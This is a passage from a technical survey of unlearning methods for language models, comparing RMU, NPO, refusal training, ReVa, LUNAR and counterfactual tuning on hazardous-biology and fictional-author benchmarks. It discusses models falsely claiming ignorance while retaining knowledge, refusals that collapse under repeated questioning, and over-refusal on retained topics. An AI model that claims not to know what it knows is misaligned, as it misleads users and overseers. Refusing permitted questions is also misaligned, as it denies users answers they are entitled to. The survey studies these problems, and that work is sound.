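where $M_{\mathrm{frozen}}$ comes from an untouched copy of the model. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$. Experiments on Zephyr-7B typically use the seventh of its 32 layers, with $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$, and change only weights in that layer and the two before it. Li and colleagues had found that activations of unusual size in an early layer are hard for the later layers to process.

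RMU harms a model's other abilities much less than gradient ascent does. In Li and colleagues' tests, Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The WMDP-Bio scores of two larger models, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, fell from about 75% to 30.7% and 34.0%, respectively.

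Like NPO, RMU has no target answer. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) assume that RMU has worked perfectly, so that every forget-set token produces the same vector $c\,u$ plus a small random error. The later layers then receive almost the same input whatever the user asked, so their next-token scores vary around a fixed average and carry hardly any information about the question. Dang and colleagues conclude that the model will give "wrong or nonsense responses".

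Dang and colleagues asked Zephyr-7B 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP before and after RMU, and recorded the highest token score at each of the first 30 positions in every answer. After RMU, these top scores were generally lower and varied less. They interpret this as lower confidence, which is plausible but doesn't follow directly, because probabilities depend on the gaps between scores. Two tokens with scores of 20 and 10, for example, have the same probabilities as two with scores of 12 and 2.

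Their analysis also gives no way to predict how often the response will be wrong and how often it will be nonsense. Taken literally, it predicts much the same output for every forget-set question. But the energy supplement answer about rofecoxib came from Gu and colleagues' RMU model, and although it is false, it still describes something taken by mouth. Some information about the question apparently reached the later layers, which RMU had not changed, and they turned it into grammatical English. The part of the model that writes fluent sentences still works, which may be why RMU produces confabulations where gradient ascent produces noise.

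RMU's effect also depends on $c$, the length of its target activation. Dang and colleagues found that a larger $c$ lowered the WMDP score faster but eventually reduced the MMLU score too. With $c$ fixed at 6.5, RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 and failed in the later ones, where activations are already longer than 6.5. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target length in proportion to the length of each text's original activation. Applied at the seventh layer, it lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for RMU in the same study, but reduced the MMLU score slightly more.

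### Two relatives of RMU

RMU adds the forget and retain losses together, so a step that helps one can undo the other. *BLUR* (2025) instead gives the forget loss priority and removes from each training step the components on which the two losses conflict. Combined with RMU, it lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score to 26.9% with almost no further drop in MMLU. Combined with NPO, it lowered the WMDP-Bio score from NPO's 42.5% to 27.6% and raised MMLU from 40.0% to 48.4%. BLUR can therefore make forgetting with either method more precise, but it does not train the model to give a different answer.

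ME+GD, from Yuan and colleagues, stands for maximum entropy plus gradient descent. Gu and colleagues classify it with RMU, although its loss acts on the model's output probabilities and not on its internal activations. The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ME}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t\,\Vert\,\mathcal{U}\big)\right]$$

where $P_t$ is the model's probability distribution for token $t$, and $\mathcal{U}$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero when they match. "Gradient descent" refers to ordinary training on the retain set.

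This loss does have a target, and therefore a floor, but the target is complete uncertainty rather than an answer. Yuan and colleagues chose it because a model with random weights is close to that state and knows nothing about the forget set. They also wanted the model to avoid writing anything relevant, to reduce the risk of hallucination. In one TOFU example, a Llama-2 model still gave the correct answer word for word after the first pass through the forget set. After the second pass it produced a jumble of syllables and stray symbols, and after every later pass it produced noise. In that example, at least, the model went from the correct answer to noise without confabulating in between.

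### How often the models refuse

Gu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of these methods on hazardous biology, testing nine methods mainly on Zephyr-7B and also on Llama-3-8B. Five train against the old answer: GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, and versions of GradDiff and NPO modified to make the unlearning less sensitive to later weight changes. RMU, BLUR and ME+GD form a second group. The ninth method trains the model to say "I don't know".

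The researchers used WMDP-Bio's usual four-option questions to measure how much each model had forgotten. They also gave the models about 1,200 of these questions without the options, so each model had to write its own answer. They did this with and without a reminder to refuse when unsure. A program searched the answers for refusals by looking for phrases such as "I don't know" and "unable to answer". Whenever it found one, the researchers asked the model whether it was really sure it did not know.

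The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B. The last two columns show how much general ability each model kept.

| Model | Refused | Refused and stood by it | General-knowledge questions answered correctly | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% | 1,591 | 58.5 |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 1,597 | 57.5 |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% | 1,560 | 57.7 |
| ME+GD | 3.58% | 3.10% | 1,496 | 54.0 |

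None of these methods made the model admit ignorance often, and RMU appears to have made it slightly less willing to, though that small drop means very little. When Gu and colleagues checked their phrase-matching program against another language model's judgement of 4,000 answers, they found that it wrongly counted 2.3% of the non-refusals as refusals. Errors at that rate could account for every refusal in the first two rows and for much of the ME+GD figure. Only BLUR's 8.76%, about 105 of 1,200 questions, is clearly higher.

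The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.7% on the multiple-choice version. If it guessed at random whenever it lacked the answer, it knew about 53% of the answers and guessed at the other 47%. Yet it refused fewer than 2% of the open questions, so it already had a habit of answering questions when it didn't know the answer before RMU was applied. RMU increased the number of questions to which that habit applied. By the same arithmetic, the 31.2% that Li and colleagues measured after RMU corresponds to knowing only about 8% of the answers.

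This makes it harder to attribute the dishonesty to RMU. A Zephyr-7B retrained without the forget set would probably also have answered nearly every question, so RMU's low refusal rate is roughly what the retraining standard requires. RMU fails the honesty standard that Gu and colleagues apply, but the model already failed it before unlearning.

Refusals were even rarer with the methods that train against the old answer. The second model refused 5.92% of the questions before unlearning, 0.21% after either NPO or GradDiff, and none after SimNPO. (The heading of these results names Llama-3-8B, but the accompanying text mentions Qwen3-8B.) Its WMDP-Bio score fell from 71.1% to about 28% with each of the three methods.

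These models had lost far more than biology. After NPO, the number of general-knowledge questions Zephyr-7B answered correctly fell from 1,591 to 53, and the model followed none of the instructions in a separate test. GradDiff did equally badly. After SimNPO, Zephyr-7B still answered 1,332 questions correctly, but the second model answered only 39. An NPO model that responds to a question about rofecoxib with a row of asterisks may therefore have lost the ability to answer anything, not just its knowledge of rofecoxib. Gu and colleagues downloaded most of these models instead of training them, so the damage may partly reflect someone else's training settings.

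### Certainty about irrelevant tokens

Gu and colleagues measured low first-token entropy after gradient ascent and NPO, which suggests that a broken model isn't necessarily unsure of everything. On a multiple-choice question, the first token should be the letter of an option. These models put nearly all the probability on a few irrelevant tokens and almost none on the correct letter. The original model and the RMU model had lower, more even scores.

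The squeezing effect explains why probability concentrates, but not why it concentrates on rare tokens, since squeezing favours tokens that were already likely. This probably happens because all questions share the same weights. A sensible second choice for one forget-set question is often part of the old answer to another, so training penalises it too. Training does not penalise tokens that never occur in the forget set, so the probability shifts to them.

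These methods don't always produce extreme certainty. The Gemma model in *ReLearn* ended up spreading its probability over random tokens, giving high entropy. On TOFU, Mekala and colleagues found that NPO models gave their own answers a lower average probability than retrained models did, though those figures cover whole answers, not just the first token, and come from models that had forgotten less. Gu and colleagues' result therefore applies to their models at the start of a multiple-choice answer and needn't hold throughout a longer reply.

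RMU shows the opposite combination. An earlier version of the study, which Gu and colleagues presented in 2025, describes RMU models as "internally confused", which agrees with the lower token scores that Dang and colleagues recorded. Yet the answer about the energy supplement shows no doubt. If both observations hold for the same answers, an RMU confabulation is confident in its wording but not in its probabilities.

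Noise can also come from great uncertainty. A model trained with ME+GD gives every token nearly the same probability, but a program that always picks the most probable token will still pick one. Yuan and colleagues' ME+GD model repeated a single Cyrillic letter when asked about Nakamura's books, and a model with random weights repeated the Portuguese word "depois". Such output looks just like the repetition that gradient ascent produces.

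*BLADE* (2026), which also unlearns by raising entropy, sometimes produces tokens that belong to no language. The paper argues that such output reflects real uncertainty and is less likely to mislead than a plausible wrong answer, and it proposes replacing the output with "I don't know". A developer could do this for BLADE or ME+GD with a filter that detects low certainty, but the filter would miss the asterisks an NPO model produces, because the model assigns them high probability.

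### Counting fabrications and noise

Gu and colleagues say that models unlearned with RMU fabricate answers and those unlearned with NPO repeat tokens. They illustrate each claim with an answer about rofecoxib but don't count how often either happens. Judging by the RMU model's refusal rate, about 98.6% of its answers were not refusals, but those could be fabrications, noise or correct statements that survived unlearning. Li and colleagues got only gibberish when they tried to jailbreak an RMU model, so the output of RMU models isn't always coherent.

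Other researchers have developed measures that can help separate confabulation from noise. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each answer contains gibberish, which includes repetitive loops, garbled symbols and sentences that trail off into nonsense, but not refusals or coherent wrong answers. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) scores fluency, hallucination and correctness separately, so a fluent answer with a bad hallucination score is a confabulation, and one with a very low fluency score is noise. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) sorts answers into correct recall, plausible but incorrect content, and a third class it calls hallucination. That class includes both irrelevant inventions and incoherent text, so it mixes some confabulations with noise.

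Yuan and colleagues' figures allow a rough count. They made Llama-3-8B forget 20 real people it had considerable knowledge of, then asked it 20 questions about each. They measured how many of the correct answer's words appeared in the model's answer, and a program separately judged whether the model's answer implied the correct one. The figures below are for versions with ordinary training on a retain set.

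| Model | Overlap with the correct answer's words | Answers that imply the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 81% | 69% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| NPO | 51% | 7.25% |
| ME+GD | 2% | 0.25% |

After NPO, the answers shared half their words with the correct ones, but only 29 out of 400 implied the right answer. Yuan and colleagues conclude that NPO tends to produce relevant but incorrect answers, most of which are confabulations. After gradient ascent or ME+GD, the answers shared almost no words with the correct ones. A refusal would also share few words with a correct answer, so low overlap alone doesn't rule out refusals, but the printed examples from both methods are noise.

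NPO therefore produced mainly fluent falsehoods in this experiment and meaningless repetition in Gu and colleagues' biology tests. The amount of forgetting seems to account for some of the difference. Light unlearning moves the probability to the next plausible answer, while heavier unlearning removes the plausible answers too. In Mekala and colleagues' TOFU results, NPO's answers made less sense the more authors the model had to forget. Yuan and colleagues' examples follow the same pattern. When only 1% of the authors had to be forgotten, the NPO model gave an invented name for an author born in Kuwait, in a normal sentence.

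An unlearned model can still give correct answers when its unlearning statistics look best. Yuan and colleagues tracked an NPO model through ten passes over the smallest TOFU forget set. It came closest to the retrained reference on the ninth pass by TOFU's measure, with a p-value of 0.92, but 27.5% of its answers still implied the correct ones.

GPT-4o judged that the retrained reference model, which had not been trained on the forgotten authors, hallucinated on 74% of the questions about them. On TOFU, a method that imitated retraining perfectly would therefore confabulate on about three-quarters of these questions, and the noise from gradient ascent, ME+GD and heavy NPO departs from that standard.

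## Methods that teach the model to say it does not know

Yuan and colleagues recommend that unlearned models admit ignorance. The retrained TOFU model invents answers instead. A false answer about a person who asked to be forgotten can spread, and correcting it may force that person to make the facts public again. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU don't train a model to say "I don't know", so a developer has to add that training, either with examples of refusals or by shifting the model's internal activity towards the state that comes before a refusal.

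### Refusals as training answers

The simplest method keeps the questions in the forget set and replaces the answers. Yuan and colleagues draw each new answer at random from a list of 100 refusals and train the model on it in the ordinary way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IDK}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F,\; y'\sim D_{\mathrm{IDK}}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{IDK}}$ is the list and $y'$ a refusal from it. This loss can't fall below zero, so the weights don't keep drifting as they do in gradient ascent.

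Direct preference optimization (DPO), the full method behind NPO, also uses the old answer. It puts a refusal in the place of the preferred answer that NPO leaves empty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more probable relative to the old answer $y$.

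Both methods easily teach the model to refuse too much. A question about a forgotten author looks much like a question about any other author, and Yuan and colleagues found that the model's answers on the retain set deteriorated almost as fast as those on the forget set. Ordinary training on the retain set didn't prevent this, because it rewards the right answer without penalising a refusal. They therefore wrote a retain loss, answer preservation, that does both:

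$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AP}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R,\; y'\sim D_{\mathrm{IDK}}}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step raises the probability of the right answer $y$ and lowers that of the refusal $y'$, with a weight of $1/(1+(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y'\mid x))^\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is about 0.01 when the right answer is a hundred times likelier than the refusal, and 0.5 when the two are equally likely. The loss therefore has little effect until the model starts refusing questions it should answer. The combination of the two losses is called IDK+AP.

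### Refusals that cover knowledge

IDK+AP makes a refusal more likely, but its forget loss has no term for the old answer. Yuan and colleagues observed that training on refusals had little effect on the probability of the original answers. Their measure averages the probabilities of an answer's tokens, each predicted from the correct earlier tokens. Suppose the model initially gives every token of a six-token answer a probability of 90%, and training then makes it open with a refusal instead, lowering the first token's probability to 1%. The average falls only to 75%. The model now declines, but it would still complete the old answer if it were given the first token.

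In work on biology, Gu and colleagues had a language model turn research papers into questions, paired the questions with refusals, and trained Zephyr-7B on the pairs with IDK+AP. The model refused far more often than before, but its WMDP-Bio score stayed high, which they interpret as a sign that the knowledge was masked. Their second model also learned to refuse more often, and its score barely changed.

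These totals don't settle the matter. Corrected for guessing, the second model's score means that it lacked about 39% of the answers. It refused far fewer questions than that, so they could all have been questions it couldn't answer anyway. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *RULE*. They trained Llama-3-8B to refuse questions about particular real people and scored its replies by their overlap with the true answers. After training on refusals alone, the score on direct questions fell from 70.3 to 43.0, but the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.6 to 77.1. The model still had most of the knowledge and had mainly learned to refuse direct questions.

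### Moving internal activity towards refusal

A chat model already has an internal state that leads it to decline, as Ferrando and colleagues' experiments with unfamiliar names showed. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, use that state as the target for unlearning. They collect reference prompts that the model already declines to answer. These can be harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an imaginary country. They then average the activations of one layer over the reference prompts and subtract the average over the forget set:

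$$r_{\mathrm{UV}} = \frac{1}{|D_{\mathrm{ref}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\mathrm{ref}}} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_F|}\sum_{x\in D_F} a(x)$$

The result is an "unlearning vector", which points from the forget set towards refusal. Training changes a single weight matrix so that each forget-set activation $a(x)$ moves to $a(x) + r_{\mathrm{UV}}$ while retain-set activations stay unchanged. Shen and colleagues choose the layer by looking for refusals that sound as if the model lacks the information, not as if it objects to a harmful request.

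LUNAR shifts the model's representation of every forget-set question by the same amount, so the differences between questions remain. This may be why its refusals mention what the user asked. On PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts, a LUNAR model replied that it could not determine the effective date of the contract between the two companies in the question, while a model trained with DPO replied that it wasn't sure what the user was asking.

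Shen and colleagues aim for a model that behaves like a retrained one, which they expect to state that it cannot respond. But in their own example, the retrained model gave a date that was about four years off. On their measure of refusal quality, which compares answers by meaning with a set of good refusals, LUNAR scored 0.68 with Llama-2-7B, DPO 0.52 and the retrained model 0.36. LUNAR therefore comes closer to the honesty standard by moving away from the retraining standard. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which *LUNAR*'s first author co-wrote, likewise states that refusals may be desirable for safety but depart from the goal of behaving as if the data had never been seen.

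They also tested LUNAR on biology, where Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 64.7% to 55.3%. After the same correction for guessing, the model kept about three-quarters of what it had known. Their settings may have put older methods at a disadvantage, since RMU lowered the score only to 45.2% in the same comparison, against 31.2% in Li and colleagues' tests. Still, a developer who relied on LUNAR's fluent refusals on invented contracts would have badly overestimated how much biology knowledge it removes.

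ReVa, Gu and colleagues' own method, starts from a model that has already been through RMU or BLUR. The researchers give this model 20 questions nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a particular named man has in his brain, along with an instruction to admit ignorance. They record the activations just before the model begins its reply and average them into a refusal direction $r$. The forget loss is RMU's, with $r$ in place of the random direction $u$:

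$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ReVa}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert M_\theta(t) - c\,r\big\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The later layers already turn this refusal state into "I don't know", whereas their response to RMU's random target is unpredictable. ReVa also acts much later in the network, at layer 18 of 32 in its best version, while RMU acts at layer 7. ReVa took about six minutes to train, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

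ReVa has to be applied after RMU has scrambled the model's representations of the hazardous subject. When Gu and colleagues applied it to an unmodified Zephyr-7B, the model still scored 64.7% on WMDP-Bio, the same as before, and refused only 2.4% of the questions. This is closer to no effect than to the "superficial refusal" they describe. It probably happens because ReVa trains on research papers while the test consists of questions, and a small change at one late layer doesn't carry over from papers to questions unless RMU has already disrupted the subject.

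### Asking a second time

A user who doubts a refusal will probably just ask again. Gu and colleagues therefore multiply the refusal rate by the share of refusals that hold:

$$\text{two-round refusal rate} = \text{refusal rate} \times \frac{\text{questions refused in both rounds}}{\text{questions refused in the first round}}$$

The table gives results for three Zephyr-7B models that combine an unlearning method with training to refuse. RMU+IDK went through RMU and then two passes of IDK+AP.

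| Model | Refused in the first round | Refused in both rounds | Share of refusals that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU+IDK | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU+ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR+ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

Each model initially refused between 730 and 772 of the 1,200 questions. After the first round, RMU+IDK still refused about 314 of the questions it had initially refused, RMU+ReVa 545 and BLUR+ReVa 756. A single-round test would have ranked RMU+IDK above RMU+ReVa. Some of BLUR+ReVa's stability may come from BLUR, since a model treated with BLUR alone maintained three-quarters of its few refusals, while an RMU model dropped most of its refusals.

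IDK+AP does even worse without RMU. On the second model, only 35% of refusals held after training, compared with 94% before. So although first-round refusals more than doubled, the two-round rate went from 5.6% to 5.3%. By this measure, the model abandoned all the refusals that training had added after one follow-up.

The second round is a mild and slightly odd test, because the model only has to answer yes or no when asked whether it is sure it doesn't know. A model that agrees with everything would get a perfect score, and answering "No" drops the claim of ignorance without revealing anything. The wording may also be unfair to IDK+AP, because at least some of the responses in its training data refuse to discuss biological weapons without claiming ignorance. A model trained on those could reasonably answer that it isn't sure it doesn't know.

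A longer test by Gu and colleagues avoids some of these problems. They put reworded follow-up questions to a ReVa model over five rounds, and its refusal rate fell from 64% to 52%, 41%, 32% and finally 25%. Even the better method therefore weakens under repeated questioning. When such a model stops refusing, it probably confabulates a wrong answer in most cases, because the RMU+ReVa model's multiple-choice score suggests it knew only about 7% of the answers.

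### Attention Shifting

*Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (Tan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dilemma between two kinds of unlearning. "Aggressive" methods such as gradient ascent remove the target knowledge but damage the model. "Conservative" methods steer the model towards a substitute and preserve its abilities, but the substitute may be a paraphrase of the fact or a falsehood. The paper's alternative, Attention Shifting, tries to block the model's access to the fact without giving it a substitute.

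It works on the attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the others. A token counts as important if masking it changes the model's uncertainty about what comes next by more than a set threshold. In forget-set text, the method lowers the attention $a_{ij}$ that token $i$ pays to each important token $j$ and rescales the rest:

$$\hat a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,(1-\lambda m_j)}{\sum_k a_{ik}\,(1-\lambda m_k)}$$

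where $m_j$ is 1 for important tokens and 0 for others, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If a token pays 60% of its attention to "father" and 40% to function words, a $\lambda$ of 0.9 cuts the share of "father" to 13%. Training fits small added modules to these reduced patterns. On retained text it does the reverse and slightly strengthens attention to the important tokens.

Tan and colleagues used Attention Shifting to make a Llama-2 model forget five of the invented authors in TOFU. Afterwards the model answered 76% of questions about other invented authors correctly, up from 70%, and 80% of general questions, down from 83%. The corresponding scores were 23% and 32% after gradient ascent, and 68% and 67% after gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retained data. They were 56% and 50% after ULD, a conservative method that subtracts the outputs of a helper model trained on the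 forget set. GPT-4 judged that the Attention Shifting model never reproduced a forgotten fact and never hallucinated on the original questions. Its hallucination rate rose to 5–7% when the questions were reworded or noisy.

The researchers also tested three sizes of the open model GPT-Neo on TDEC, a benchmark of text that models memorised in pretraining. All the methods had to make the target text equally hard to extract, and Attention Shifting kept the most accuracy, up to 10% more than the other methods. It did less well than on TOFU. TDEC's web text is full of code, links and email addresses, which makes it difficult to tell which tokens carry the facts.

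The hallucination rate of zero does not show that the model admits ignorance, because nothing in the method trains it to say "I don't know" and Tan and colleagues don't report how often it did. In one of their examples, the model is asked where the author Evelyn Desmet was born and answers "Nobody knows." This is a claim about the world, not about what the model knows, and it is false because in TOFU she was born in Brussels. In another example, the output breaks off into garbled text. A low hallucination rate can therefore include garbled text and false claims that resemble abstentions, as well as real abstentions. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method suppresses behaviour and that traces of the knowledge may remain.

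### When is "I don't know" honest?

"I don't know" is a claim that can be false, unlike a row of asterisks. If a model gives that answer about rofecoxib but would pick "COX-2 inhibitor" from a list, the answer is false. The model could decline truthfully by saying that it won't discuss the subject. Gu and colleagues' program counts both replies as refusals, so its refusal rate doesn't separate false statements from openly stated policy. A developer who means to hide knowledge rather than remove it loses nothing by using the truthful wording.

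Once the knowledge is gone, a model that says it does not know is usually right. The RMU+ReVa model could answer about 7% of the questions and refused 61%, so even if it refused every question it could have answered, nearly nine in ten of its refusals were accurate. Gu and colleagues also want a model to recognise its ignorance and maintain that position. RMU+IDK does not meet this standard, although its refusals are about as accurate, because it has learned to associate refusal with the subject and stops refusing under light pressure. ReVa does better, but it also ties refusal to biology texts rather than to gaps in the model's knowledge.

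A refusal would be more convincing if it appeared without any refusals in the training data. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, come close to this with a method called DF-MCQ. They generate 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about a person and train the model to give every option the same probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{unlearn}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(c \mid x_i)\,\Vert\,\hat P(c \mid x_i)\big)$$

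where $c$ runs over the option letters and $\hat P$ is the flat distribution. A second term keeps the original probabilities for questions about other people. Llama-3.1-8B then declined 92.7% of open questions about the forgotten people, up from none, though it had seen only option letters in training. Its accuracy on five-option questions fell from 74.3% to 18.9%, just below the 20% expected from guessing.

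This fits Ferrando and colleagues' account, in which a chat model declines to answer once it no longer recognizes a name, but there are two reasons for caution. Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused, so the refusals weren't simply a by-product. The method also trains directly for chance-level accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a separate yes-or-no test is more informative. When the model had to choose, it said yes to 78% of true statements about the forgotten people and to between 58% and 66% of false ones. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only 23 true statements, but it could also mean that the model retains a faint trace of the facts.

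### What refusal costs elsewhere

Yuan and colleagues also measured over-refusal in their experiment with 20 real people. Neighbour utility is the harmonic mean of several scores on questions about 20 other people who were in neither training set, so one score near zero pulls it down. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz.

| Model | Neighbour utility | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.61 | 51% |
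| DPO with ordinary retain training | 0.00 | 9% |
| IDK with ordinary retain training | 0.00 | 25% |
| IDK+AP | 0.53 | 34% |

Without answer preservation, these models responded to questions about other people much as they did to questions about the people they were meant to forget. Answer preservation fixed most of this, but the model still lost a third of its correct quiz answers. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the problem, since scores hardly changed in any of the runs. This is probably because a model that picks from a list of answers has no opportunity to refuse.

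In Gu and colleagues' tests, Zephyr-7B kept nearly all its general knowledge after IDK+AP training, answering 1,502 questions correctly compared with 1,591 before. But it followed instructions in only 27% of cases, down from 99%. Their second model showed no such drop, so the training may have suited Zephyr poorly. With RMU+ReVa, Zephyr answered 1,592 questions correctly and followed instructions 95% of the time.

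Further training can help a model distinguish what to refuse from what to answer. Zhang, Jin and colleagues follow refusal training with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a program rewards it for refusing questions about a forgotten person, such as Stephen King, and for giving real answers to the same questions about someone similar, such as J.K. Rowling. The overlap with forgotten answers fell from 57.1 to 27.7, while the score on neighbouring topics fell from 77.4 to 73.7, compared with 87.6 for the original model. When the researchers replaced the questions about similar people with unrelated ones, the neighbouring score fell to 23.6 because the model refused almost everything. *ASRU* (2026) reports that steering models that handle both images and text towards refusal also made them needlessly refuse questions about retained material, and it again corrected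 this with reinforcement learning on near neighbours of the forget set.

Over-refusal can also grow as deletion requests accumulate. Yuan and colleagues used IDK+AP to make a TOFU model forget a tenth of the authors nine times in a row. The model still answered questions about the remaining authors, but by the last rounds it had lost most of its score on general knowledge, which the shrinking retain set no longer protected. Adding unrelated instructions to the retain set largely prevented this loss.

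## Methods that teach the model a false answer

Refusal training replaces the old answer with a refusal, but models trained this way also tend to refuse questions they should still answer. Some developers instead train the model on an invented answer. They intend the model to confabulate, and hope it will still talk normally about a forgotten person or book while getting the facts wrong. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, call this "counterfactual tuning" and report that researchers increasingly use it.

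### "Who's Harry Potter?"

The idea goes back to *Who's Harry Potter?*, in which Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7b forget the Harry Potter books. They saw two problems with gradient ascent. If a sentence in the books ends "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising the last word mostly damages the model's grasp of how people introduce themselves. And if training makes "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model answers "Hermione" instead. They therefore wanted to replace each word with the one that a model that had never read the books would have predicted.

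To find it, they trained a second copy of the model further on the books, which made it even readier to mention them. If a word's score rose in that copy, the word was probably specific to Harry Potter, and they marked it down:

$$v_{\mathrm{generic}} = v_{\mathrm{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\mathrm{reinforced}} - v_{\mathrm{baseline}}\big)$$

Each $v$ is a model's list of scores for the possible next tokens, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The paper sets $\alpha$ to 5. If "Ron" scores 10 in the original model and 12 in the copy, its generic score is 0, so a neutral word that scores 7 in both models now ranks above it.

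The formula does little where the original model is already almost certain of the next word, because further training can hardly raise that word's score. So they also replaced about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic ones ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy") and recorded what the original model predicted next in the altered text. They then combined these predictions with the formula's and trained the model to produce the combined predictions on the unaltered books.

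This took about one hour on a single graphics processor. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model now replied that he was a British actor, writer and director, and it named a talking cat and a dragon as his two best friends. Its score for familiarity with the books, measured on 300 prompts based on them, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its scores on common benchmarks fell by less than three percentage points.

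Some answers mixed old knowledge with new inventions. When Eldan and Russinovich asked for famous fictional schools, the model listed Hogwarts but placed it in a "Harry Hex" series by another novelist. They released the model so that others could look for what remained. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* reports that the model easily produced correct facts about Harry Potter when the questions took a different form, so the false answers had masked at least part of the knowledge. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) also concludes that removing knowledge of Harry Potter is harder than the original work had suggested.

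### AltPO

Mekala and colleagues' AltPO lowers the old answer as well as raising invented ones. It uses the DPO loss, with an invented answer in the place of the refusal $y'$, and adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AltPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + w\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_R}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength of the retain term. Suppose training makes the invented answer ten times as probable as it was and the old answer a tenth as probable. With $\beta = 1$, the forget loss for that question falls from 1.39 to 0.02, so it can fall little further and the model's parameters stop changing.

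The invented answers come from the model itself, so they resemble what it would normally write. Mekala and colleagues argue that this makes training more stable than training on stock refusals, which are so unlike the model's usual answers that they require larger changes to the weights. Invented answers from a base model that had not been trained on the TOFU authors were equally good.

Both halves of the forget loss mattered. When Mekala and colleagues kept only the half that makes invented answers more likely, 95% of the model's replies about forgotten authors were sensible, but its forget quality was about $10^{-12}$, presumably because it had learned the invented answers while keeping the facts. With both halves, forget quality rose to 0.74. They also tried ordinary training on invented answers alone, which they consider close to Eldan and Russinovich's method, and it failed in the same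 way. This fits the finding that facts about Harry Potter remained in the model Eldan and Russinovich trained.

AltPO trains on several invented answers to each question, so that the model doesn't repeat a single one with certainty and spread it as misinformation. In ordinary training, a model that sees one birthplace every time fits its data best by giving that birthplace a probability of 100%. If it sees five different birthplaces equally often, it does best by giving each 20%. The table shows results for different numbers of invented answers per question on the largest TOFU split. Confidence is the probability the model gives to its own answers.

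| Model | Forget quality | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AltPO, 1 alternative | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| AltPO, 2 alternatives | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| AltPO, 5 alternatives | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| AltPO, 10 alternatives | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Retrained reference | 1.0 | 0.89 |

AltPO with a single alternative answer barely passed TOFU's threshold of 0.05, but its confidence of 0.87 was the closest to that of the retrained model, whose invented answers had similarly high confidence. Mekala and colleagues prefer the lower confidence that comes with several alternatives, departing from the retraining standard for the sake of honesty. A developer who uses only one alternative also chooses a specific falsehood about a person and will distribute it to every user, whereas a retrained model's inventions are accidents of training.

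### False reasoning as well as false answers

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a forgotten fact can reappear in those steps. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model, and 260 questions about private details of public figures. Half of the questions formed the forget set, and the model answered 80% of those correctly before unlearning. Training it to refuse in the final answer cut this to 5%, but the reasoning still leaked the information, with a leak score of 0.64, down from 0.79. The same training cut accuracy on the retained half from 79% to 10%.

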